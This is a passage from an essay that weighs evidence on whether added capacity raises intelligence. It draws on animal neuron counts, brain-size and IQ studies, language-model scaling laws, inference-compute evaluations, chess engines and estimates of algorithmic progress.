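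Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) counted neurons in 28 bird species and found part of the explanation. Parrots and songbirds, which include ravens, have very small, tightly packed neurons, about twice as many as a primate brain of the same weight. A raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in its pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the cortex, while a chimpanzee has 6 or 7 billion in its cortex. The chimpanzee's brain is almost 30 times as heavy as the raven's, but it has only five or six times as many neurons in these regions. That is still a large difference in capacity, yet the two animals differ little in performance.

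### What a honey bee can do

*Are Bigger Brains Better?* (Chittka and Niven, 2009) reviews what insects can do with very few neurons. A honey bee has fewer than a million, about a hundred-thousandth as many as a person, yet it can learn to recognise human faces in photographs and to count landmarks up to about four.

Bees can also learn an abstract rule. Giurfa and colleagues (2001) trained bees to fly into a maze past a coloured disc and then choose the branch marked with the same colour. When the researchers replaced the colours with striped patterns, the bees kept choosing the matching branch, although they had never been rewarded for matching patterns. Other bees learned to choose the branch that was different.

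Chittka and Niven argue that such tasks need little circuitry, perhaps a few hundred neurons for simple counting. In their view, large brains mostly contain larger neurons and more copies of the same circuits. The extra copies allow sharper vision, finer movement and more memory, but not necessarily new kinds of thought.

This weakens the fifth premise without refuting it. The bees show that an ability which looks advanced may need little capacity, so passing one impressive test is weak evidence of a large capacity. But a bee that can match colours is still far from able to prove a theorem, and a task that needs very little capacity can't show what more capacity would add.

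### Long lives and unsuitable tests

Larger-brained species also tend to live longer and grow up more slowly, which gives them more time to learn. If a chimpanzee does better than a marmoset, part of the reason may be its years of extra experience, and a larger brain might be much less useful without them.

A test can also suit one species better than another. For years elephants failed to use sticks to reach food, which chimpanzees do readily. Foerder and colleagues (2011) suggested that an elephant holding a stick in its trunk can't use the trunk to smell or feel for the food. They hung fruit out of reach of a seven-year-old elephant named Kandula, who ignored the sticks but later rolled a large cube under the fruit and stood on it. An elephant's low score on a stick test is therefore weak evidence of low intelligence.

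Van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, note that primates with better depth vision or more complex use of their hands tend to have larger brains, so sensing and movement might explain differences in brain size without any reference to intelligence. Song, Heldstab and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size*, warn that the link between brain size and test results could then be spurious, and cite recent work in which fish did as well as primates on various tests. If so, the fifth premise would lose some of its best evidence, but the second would gain support, because much of a large brain would serve the senses and the limbs.

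Culture complicates any comparison that includes people. Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged about two and a half, whose brains were already more than twice as large as a chimpanzee's. The children did no better on tests about space, quantities and cause and effect, but they did much better at learning from demonstrations. The chimpanzees were mostly older, so the results don't show what the two species can eventually do. But they suggest that the human advantage depends heavily on learning from others, which lets each person start from what earlier generations worked out.

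### Brain volume and test scores in people

Comparing people with one another avoids many of these problems, because they belong to one species and can all take the same tests. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. The square of that correlation, just under 6 per cent, is the share of the variation in IQ that brain volume accounts for statistically.

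Pooled estimates can be too high if researchers tend to publish only positive results. Nave and colleagues (2019) reduced this risk by announcing their analysis in advance and using brain scans of 13,608 adults from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They found a correlation of 0.19 between brain size and scores on a short reasoning test, so brain size accounted for just under 4 per cent of the variation in scores. The correlation remained after they adjusted for height, so it doesn't just reflect taller people having larger heads. A later review by Pietschnig and colleagues (2022) covered more than 26,000 people and again found a correlation of 0.24. The estimate ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on which studies they included and how they combined them.

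These correlations imply small differences in IQ. A standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people vary, is 15 points for IQ and roughly a tenth of average brain volume. With a correlation of 0.24, people whose brains are a tenth larger than average would score, on average, 3.6 points (0.24 × 15) above the mean. With a correlation of 0.19, they would score just under 3 points above it.

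This relationship gives a rough estimate of how extra capacity would affect intelligence. Freeing the part of the brain that handles organs and movement would give thought up to 1.3 times as much capacity. If that helped as much as having a brain 30 per cent larger, it would add 9 to 11 IQ points. The estimate is generous, because a person born with a larger brain has had a lifetime to develop its connections, whereas tissue freed from other work would have to be retrained. It also assumes that brain volume causes the difference in scores, and that scores keep rising linearly with volume beyond the range in which most people fall.

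The first assumption has some support. Wealth, nutrition and schooling differ between families and could affect both brain size and test scores, but siblings usually share much of their upbringing. Lee and colleagues (2019) compared siblings in a sample of about 1,000 people and found that the one with the larger brain still tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.18 after allowing for measurement error. At least part of the relationship therefore seems to come from something other than family circumstances.

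Schooling affects IQ more than brain volume does. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) combined data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ by 1 to 5 points, about the gain expected from a brain 10 per cent larger. Average scores also rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. If each 10 per cent increase in brain size adds 3.6 points, brains would have had to grow by more than 80 per cent to produce a 30-point rise on their own. They did not, so nearly all of the rise must have come from changes in how people lived and learned, and in how familiar they were with tests.

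## What added compute buys in AI systems

AI systems provide the cleanest test of the fifth premise, that more capacity on a task yields more intelligent performance. Animals differ in too many ways for a comparison of their brains to isolate the effect of capacity. Engineers can come closer to isolating it because they can build the same kind of machine in several sizes, or let one machine work for longer.

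Engineers can add compute during training, which produces a better model for every later task, or at inference, where the model uses it on a single problem. The full-capacity argument is about inference, since it concerns a finished mind with more capacity to apply to a given theorem. A machine with twice the FLOP/s can apply twice the total compute to that theorem in an hour. But most claims that intelligence increases with compute are based on training.

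### How prediction error falls

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. It gives every possible token a probability, and its error is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The error is zero if p is 1 and about 2.1 if p is 1/8. The model's loss is its average error over a large body of text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find out how the loss depends on a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. They fitted this formula, which researchers call a scaling law:

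L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is partly unpredictable. Nobody can be sure which name follows "My sister is called".
- A/N^α is the extra error from having a limited number of parameters.
- B/D^β is the extra error from training on a limited amount of text.

Training takes a total of about 6ND FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget C has to choose between a larger model and more text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) goes through the calculation. Replacing D with C/(6N) leaves N as the only unknown, and the loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. If the developer always makes the best choice, the reducible error, meaning everything above E, is proportional to

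C^(−αβ/(α + β))

With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, reducible error scales as compute to the power −0.155. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible error by 30 per cent (10^(−0.155) ≈ 0.70). Halving it takes nearly 90 times the compute.

The total loss falls by a much smaller proportion than the reducible error. With about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the formula gives a reducible error of 0.22 on top of an E of 1.69. Ten times the compute lowers the reducible error to 0.16 and the total loss from 1.92 to 1.85. The model then gives the right token about 7 per cent more probability on average.

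DeepMind trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues then used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and over four times as much training text, and Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests. Earlier advice had been to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the better split between model size and training text was by itself equivalent to having 1.75 to 4 times as much compute.

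The original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and refitted the formula, getting α = 0.348, β = 0.366 and E = 1.82. The new fit implies about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used to train Chinchilla, whereas their own fit implied about 70. One of the original researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. With the new exponents, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by 34 per cent instead of 30 per cent, and halving that error takes about 50 times the compute.

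The ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter is now mostly of historical interest. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it costs less to run.

The general pattern has held up better than the constants. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) tests the pattern on networks whose units send pulses, a little as neurons do. A law fitted to small models predicted a loss of 2.74 for a model trained with ten times as much compute as any of them, and the measured loss was 2.76. So added compute lowers prediction error reliably, but slowly. The philosopher Toby Ord, summarising his essays in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, says the laws show "extremely poor returns to scale".

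### What lower error does for ability

A 30 per cent cut in reducible error doesn't make a model 30 per cent more intelligent, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens are easy. A model can get nearly every word of a proof right and still get a crucial step wrong. In *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026), a model with only half a billion parameters correctly predicted 92 to 95 per cent of the tokens in answers to mathematics and programming problems. By the paper's estimate, the hardest tenth of the tokens accounted for 64 to 80 per cent of the compute needed.

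Small improvements in accuracy can also have a large effect on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake in 37 per cent of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time will do so in 90 per cent. A modest fall in the error rate could therefore look like a sudden new ability.

Predicting such changes from the loss is difficult. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing results and found that task performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that on some tasks performance gets worse as models grow, or gets worse before it improves. If someone asks for a famous quotation with a different last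 word, a larger model may be more likely to give the original word because it has memorised the quotation better.

Loss is a better guide to a model's abilities when the training text stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that, in that case, models with the same loss have similar abilities, even if their size and design differ. A model's abilities at a given loss seem to depend largely on its training text.

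A more direct approach is to leave the loss aside and measure how hard a problem each size of model can solve. Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, did this with five models from one family, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. In one task, the models had to add up a list of whole numbers between 0 and 100. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as the list got longer:

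p(n) ≈ p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−n/ν)

Here n is the length of the list, p₀ is the chance of success on the shortest lists, p∞ is the small chance that remains on extremely long ones, and ν is the length scale over which performance decays. For the smallest model ν was about 26 numbers, and for the largest about 364. The largest model had 47 times as many parameters as the smallest and could handle lists about 14 times as long. On the fitted trend, doubling the parameters multiplied ν by 1.61.

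This supports the fifth premise, though with diminishing returns. It also illustrates that capacity can't replace the right method. The larger models did not use noticeably fewer tokens to reach a correct answer, and each of their tokens takes more computation. A pocket calculator has the right method, so it can add 500 numbers without error using hardly any computation.

### Thinking for longer

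Since 2024, developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so that extra compute at inference improves the answers more. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that on three tests of science and mathematics, a model without this training would have needed about ten times as much training compute to match a model with it.

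Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that graphs of these gains usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each step to the right multiplies the compute by ten. A straight line on such a graph means that each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much compute as the one before, though it is easy to misread as steady progress.

Long tasks can create a similar false impression. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a job twice as long takes about twice the compute, just as it takes a person twice the hours. A test of the fifth premise therefore has to keep the task the same while increasing the compute.

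McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than usual and let them submit unlimited answers. The table shows the rise in average score from the usual token limit (or the top of the usual range) to the new one.

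| Test | Kind of task | Tokens per attempt | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Very difficult mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Jobs carried out by typing commands | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
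| HealthBench | Difficult medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software tests already had large token limits, so their small gains come from small increases in those limits. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models levelled off within the first 16,000 tokens, and 600 times as many barely improved their results. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the newer ones were still improving at 10 million tokens. In a set of hacking challenges, all ten models the institute tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

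Extra compute helps most when the model is neither hopeless at a problem nor already good at it, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Simple probability shows why. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds one time in 20 has a 99.4 per cent chance of finding an answer in 100 attempts, while a model that succeeds one time in 10,000 has only a 1 per cent chance. Extra attempts don't help a model that always succeeds on the first.

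### Knowing which answer is right

The formula counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, but someone still has to pick out that attempt. This is easy when software can test the answer, as with a formal proof or code that must pass certain checks, but much harder with medical advice.

The scores in the table are generous because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for any correct submission, including one that the model later replaced. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most of the tests. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

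McFadyen and colleagues also tested models with and without feedback on whether each submission was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. On FrontierMath, the feedback made no clear difference, perhaps because the models could already test their ideas by running programs.

*InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems organise scattered information into a hierarchy, shows that added compute can bring little gain without a way to check answers. For one system, a higher reasoning setting used 12 per cent more tokens and did not improve the score. Combining three separate runs by majority vote took three times the compute and changed the score by half a point. Using the answer key to choose the best of the three would have added 4.5 points, so the system had produced better answers but had no way to recognise them.

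Splitting compute among several attempts can also work better than one long effort. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, calculated how fast performance should rise if a system starts afresh each time and keeps its best result. Suppose one copy of the system makes ten attempts at a problem and another copy makes one. Each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first copy wins with odds of 10 to 1. Those odds equal a 400-point lead on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. Making ten times as many attempts therefore adds 400 points, whatever the problem.

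Liu and colleagues then gave four AI agents up to 100 million tokens each on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or making a program run faster. A computer scored every solution, so checking was not an obstacle. At first, several agents improved by more than 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, which means they were building on their earlier work. At the largest budgets, all four had fallen below that rate and would have gained more from starting again. For one agent on one packing problem, three sessions of about 33 million tokens beat both a single session of 100 million and ten sessions of 10 million.

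By contrast, the best human contestants in programming competitions lasting 10 to 14 days gained more from each doubling of their working time than from the one before. In the one contest that Liu and colleagues could compare hour by hour, the agents improved quickly and then levelled off, and the top ten people overtook them within days. Liu and colleagues conclude that people go on learning about a problem while they work on it. Selecting contestants by final rank somewhat favours people in this comparison, because those who improve late are more likely to finish near the top. Even so, the results suggest that the value of extra thinking depends on how well a system learns from what it has already tried.

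What a model works out during one long effort usually doesn't carry over to the next problem, as *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes. Making the gains permanent requires more training, typically reinforcement learning, which has the model attempt problems and adjusts its weights to favour whatever succeeded. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute takes about 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute. Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the true returns may be higher, since Ord's main estimate comes from a single pair of graphs about one mathematics competition. It adds that the cost of reaching any given level of ability has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

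By a rough estimate from these results, the extra capacity in the full-capacity argument would give a machine a real but small advantage. Judging from the brain's budget, a machine with no body to run would probably have 1.2 to 2 times as much capacity for thought as a brain of the same size. FrontierMath scores rose by 11.7 points for a tenfold increase in tokens, so at that rate a doubling would add 3.5 points (11.7 × log₁₀ 2), and a factor of 1.2 would add about 1. The sample had only 12 problems, and the gain varied a lot from model to model. On problems where the machine can check its answers and keep the best, the best of twice as many attempts would beat the best of the original number two times out of three.

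### The bitter lesson

The history of AI seems to give compute a larger role. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research was the success of general methods that can use more computation. He named two such methods: search, which tries out many possibilities, and learning. Researchers kept trying to build their own understanding of a subject into their programs, and he argued that this helped for a while but that the general methods always outperformed it in the end.

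Chess is one of the examples in Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson". Many researchers had wanted programs that understood the game as people do, and were dismayed when Deep Blue won mainly by searching enormous numbers of moves. Much the same happened later in Go, speech recognition, and vision. In vision, networks that learned from examples replaced programs with hand-written rules for finding edges and shapes. The lesson was bitter because it made so much clever work seem unnecessary.

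The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. People designed the networks that succeeded in vision around the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it is in the picture. Without that assumption, the networks would have needed far more examples. Deep Blue also relied on chess knowledge that its makers had adjusted by hand with the help of grandmasters.

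Sutton's argument is about which methods to pursue as computation gets cheaper. It doesn't imply that more compute produces ability regardless of method, since the successful methods had to be discovered. His examples involve increases of many orders of magnitude over decades. Lacking a body seems likely to provide a factor of two at most, which would not have changed the outcome in any of them.

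### One scale for brains and networks

In 2022 Jacob Cannell, whose comparison of memory access in brains and chips came up earlier, made the strongest version of the claim. He proposed that the intelligence of the best systems, living or artificial, simply follows their "cumulative optimization power":

P = C × T

Here C is the rate at which a system computes and T is how long it trains. For an animal, T is roughly the time it takes to grow up. P is therefore the total amount of computing done during training. Cannell added the conditions that the system must learn flexibly and efficiently, and that its memory must be roughly in proportion to the data it learns from.

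His table covers 17 brains, brain regions and artificial networks, plus Ethereum mining. These are some of its rows:

| System | Total compute, in operations | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 | Live as a worm |
| Honey bee | 10^17 | Navigate, forage, learn simple rules |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10^17 | Sort photographs |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 | Use tools, plan |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | Write about many subjects |
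| Human | 10^25 | General intelligence |
| Ethereum mining | 5 × 10^28 | Nothing that counts as intelligent |

He calculated the figure for a honey bee by multiplying a billion synapses by 100 operations a second and by a million seconds (12 days), the time he allowed for it to mature. For a person, he used about 2 × 10^14 synapses and 30 years.

The order looks right, but Cannell ranked the systems by his own judgement. Few people would dispute his order for the six whole brains (roundworm, bee, lizard, cat, raven, human). But ranking them by number of neurons gives exactly the same order, so they provide no evidence that training time matters or that P is a better measure than size. Because the values span 14 orders of magnitude, almost any quantity that grows with brain size would fit. The artificial systems are harder to rank against brains. AlexNet has a higher P than a honey bee and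 can sort photographs into 1,000 categories, which a bee can't do, but it can't find its way to a flower.

Whether people rank above GPT-3 depends on how one counts. Cannell's higher figure for people treats neurons as if they fired 100 times a second, though he acknowledges that they average about one. Counting only the spikes that arrive would lower the human total to about 10^23, below GPT-3's. He defends the higher figure by arguing that today's chips, which work best on dense grids of numbers, would need about 100 operations to do the work of one such spike. That may be true, but it makes a brain's place on the scale depend on the hardware that people happen to build.

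Ethereum, at the bottom of the table, is a digital currency. Until September 2022, its network ran on a kind of lottery in which computers around the world made enormous numbers of guesses to earn new coins. Cannell's figure is the arithmetic the network's graphics cards could have done instead, about 5,000 times his total for a person. The guessing produced no intelligence because nothing in the network learned from one guess to the next. Cannell gives the network zero for both memory and data, so his conditions fairly rule it out.

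It is easy to rule out a lottery, but harder to rule out systems that learn badly. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with the same training compute. Cannell could correctly say that Gopher's designers divided their compute budget inefficiently, but they learned this only by comparing results. If "efficient" means getting a lot of ability from a given amount of compute, then the claim that ability follows compute in efficient systems is nearly true by definition.

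Cannell replies that evolution and commercial pressure select for efficiency, rather than his own judgement. Brains use a lot of energy, so wasteful ones are at a disadvantage, and companies that waste computing lose money. He thinks a lack of better algorithms rarely holds AI back, because ideas are easy to come up with but expensive to test. This is a reasonable explanation of why *successful* systems would lie near a single line. It also means that his table, which contains only successes apart from Ethereum, can't show how often large amounts of compute produce poor systems.

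He also addresses animals that don't seem to fit. He discounts the elephant's neurons because most of them are in the cerebellum, which has few synapses. Pilot whales may have more synapses than people, but they mature sooner and live in the open ocean, where there is less to learn and little chance to use tools. He thinks people have scaled-up but otherwise ordinary primate brains and a longer childhood, and that at some point they became good enough at passing on what they knew for culture to build up. These explanations are plausible, but each relies on something besides P, such as the richness of the surroundings or the existence of language.

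Cannell used the model to make forecasts, which can test it in a way his table can't. He expected AI to match ravens between 2016 and 2024 and people between 2026 and 2032, with about a 75 per cent chance of artificial general intelligence by 2032. For language and vision alone, he expected AI to reach human level around 2024, give or take three years.

Cannell's forecast for language looks good. By 2025 GPT-5 had scored full marks for reading and writing on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, though only 4 points out of 10 for vision. It is too early to judge the general forecast, since its period has only just begun. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games in September 2026 count in its favour, and most people who expected progress to stall soon after 2022 made worse forecasts than Cannell.

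The forecast for human-level ability assumed it would arrive around when training compute reached the human total, which happened earlier than forecast. By outside estimates, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, twice Cannell's figure for a person. It scored 27 per cent on the same test of general ability. Cannell had partly allowed for this by treating the human total as the point where success becomes possible, with the odds improving over the next few orders of magnitude. But a threshold that wide can't be used to predict whether a machine with twice the capacity of a person's brain would be more intelligent than that person.

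## Why equal compute can yield unequal ability

The full-capacity argument assumes that a brain and a machine of equal capacity can do about as much thinking. Whether this is true depends on how much it matters how a system uses its compute, which is its method. Chess is a good first example because it has an agreed scale of ability and programmers have been improving their methods for about 70 years.

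### Chess on old computers

The agreed scale is the Elo rating. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives a range for people from about 800, for a beginner, to 2,882, the highest on record. A player whose rating is d points above an opponent's can expect to win this share of the points:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 points, for example, gives 76 per cent.

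Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 30 ordinary processors and 480 special chess chips. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment to find out how much of that hardware a better program would have needed. To imitate slower computers, the experimenter limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a leading chess program, could examine. The limited program then played thousands of games against older programs and against restricted and unrestricted copies of itself.

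Stockfish 8 had a rating of around 3,400 when run at the speed of a computer from about 2019. It still reached about 3,000 at the speed of an ordinary 1997 desktop, according to the follow-up post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. Its rating fell to Kasparov's level, 2,850, at 68 million instructions per second (MIPS), roughly the speed of a 486 desktop from 1994. Moravec estimated Deep Blue's speed at 3 million MIPS, 44,000 times as much.

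That ratio is rough because Moravec had to convert the work of special chips into ordinary instructions. The post also makes a more cautious comparison with older programs on ordinary computers, which needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as Stockfish 8 to play equally well. Even this result was simulated. The experimenter did not run Stockfish 8 on a real 486 and did not limit its memory, although a 1994 machine had very little. Stockfish's advantage also shrank at the speeds of still older computers, which are too slow to do much with any method.

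Programmers in 1994 also could not easily have written Stockfish 8, because developing it took a great deal of compute, even though the finished program needs little. Its developers test proposed changes by having versions of the program play each other many thousands of times on volunteers' computers.

### Positions are not compute

Chess players also differ enormously in how many positions they examine. The figure for Kasparov is a popular estimate, and the others come from the programs' developers or testers.

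| Player | Positions per second |
|---|---|
| Kasparov, 1997 | up to 3 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | about 200 million |
| Stockfish 8, in its match with AlphaZero | about 60 million |
| AlphaZero | about 60,000 |
| Stockfish 14, 2021 | 9.2 million |

Kasparov lost to Deep Blue by only one point over six games, though he examined perhaps one position for every 70 million the machine examined. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself, examined a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish 8. Silver and colleagues (2018) report that AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games between the two programs, lost six and drew the rest. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* quotes a rating of 3,745 for Stockfish 14 on a computer that examined about a twentieth as many positions as Deep Blue. That rating comes from games between programs, so it isn't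 strictly comparable with a human rating.

AlphaZero and Kasparov used their compute to judge a few positions well, whereas Deep Blue used it to look at as many as possible. The table therefore doesn't show that AlphaZero and Kasparov needed far less compute. AlphaZero judged each position with a large neural network, which took billions of arithmetic operations. It ran on four of Google's AI chips and probably did much more arithmetic per second than Stockfish. If Kasparov's brain did the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, he had over 10^14 FLOP available for each position.

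The best method also depends on the hardware. In the LessWrong experiment, Leela Chess Zero, a program that works like AlphaZero, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a 1990s processor. Neural networks do better on chips designed for large amounts of parallel arithmetic.

In a passage quoted in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Christiano builds on his remark, cited earlier, that superhuman chess needs less than an insect's brain. He says that science clearly makes better use of human brains than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. He thinks a mind no more sophisticated than a crow's might conceivably outdo people at science if someone designed it for that. Chess gives this some support, since people once thought the game needed all of a person's intelligence. But chess has a few exact rules and a clear winner,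 which makes it unusually easy to find a method that suits it, and nobody knows whether science has a similar shortcut.

### How quickly the methods improve

AI researchers measure the quality of a method by its algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute it needs to reach a given level of performance. If one method takes 10^24 FLOP of training to match another that uses 10^25, it is ten times as efficient.

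In an early measurement, Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the training compute needed to match AlexNet at image recognition fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the factor depends on the target. An easy target makes improvements in method look small, because an old method can reach it with a little more compute. For a hard target, the old method might need an impractical amount. Hernandez and Brown suspected that 44 was too low because it leaves out the progress that first made a given level of performance possible.

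Estimates for language models conflict, but they measure different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about 3 a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the factor at about 6. Aaron Scher's analysis for MIRI, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), gives 16 to 60.

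| Estimate | Period | What fell | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | Compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy | 3 |
| Ho and colleagues | to 2025 | Compute the best models need for a given level on a scale combining 38 benchmarks | 6 |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Least compute any model has used to reach a given score on an index of 10 benchmarks | 16–60 |

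*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) mentions two other figures close to the lowest of these. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4 in 2025, and a study of the prices of openly available models estimated about 3 after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

Ho and colleagues used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to place 179 models on one scale of ability. They then assumed that

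ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much ability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the method. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because each family used the same method at several sizes. The average was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

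The weak point is k, which comes from only 12 models. Using just the Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4, and using Llama 3.1 gives 20. With further statistical uncertainty, the range is from 1 (no improvement) to 50.

Scher's method needs no such formula. For each of a series of scores, he found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports that the compute needed fell by a yearly factor of between 2 and nearly 30,000, depending on the score. The median was 16, and an average that gave more weight to the better-supported lines was 57. One commenter objected that two inefficiently trained models had distorted the results. When Scher removed them, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The commenter withdrew that objection but still considered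 the method unreliable, because reasonable choices changed the answer so much.

Scher measured how fast others catch up with a level of ability that someone has already reached. Catching up is easier than reaching that level first, partly because of distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, called its teacher. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability for 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Later models may also do better on benchmarks because developers have prepared them for those tests.

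Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. Even the low estimates are large compared with what a machine might gain from having no body, which is at most a factor of two in usable capacity for most kinds of thought. At a factor of 3 a year, better methods save a developer that much compute in under eight months, and at a factor of 10 in under four.

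### A better model from less training

GPT-5, a recent example, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. This is an outside estimate from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), as OpenAI hadn't published either figure. Yet GPT-5 scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a gap equal to about a year of progress by the best models. OpenAI's earlier models had each used around 100 times as much training compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern.

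Epoch AI attributes this to post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers train it to do useful tasks. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for learning to predict text as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made post-training far more valuable. As a rough illustration, Epoch AI supposes that a developer spends $200 million on text prediction and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, the developer could get the same performance by spending $20 million on text prediction and $2 million on post-training.

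The comparison overstates what the method did by itself, because GPT-5 can also reason at length before answering, which uses more compute at inference. OpenAI also may not have used less compute to develop GPT-5, since Epoch AI's figures cover only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Its *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites press reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

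### Methods that need scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that method and compute are closely connected rather than separate routes to ability.

At the estimated rate of 3 times a year, language models became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiply to a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together gave only 7.9 because they partly overlapped.

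Gundlach and colleagues then compared designs at several sizes. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, gives a model direct access to every earlier token. The older LSTM design reads tokens in order and carries forward a summary. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. They attributed a further factor of 3.7 to a better division of compute between model size and training text, and about 2.6 to everything else, for a combined factor of 3,360.

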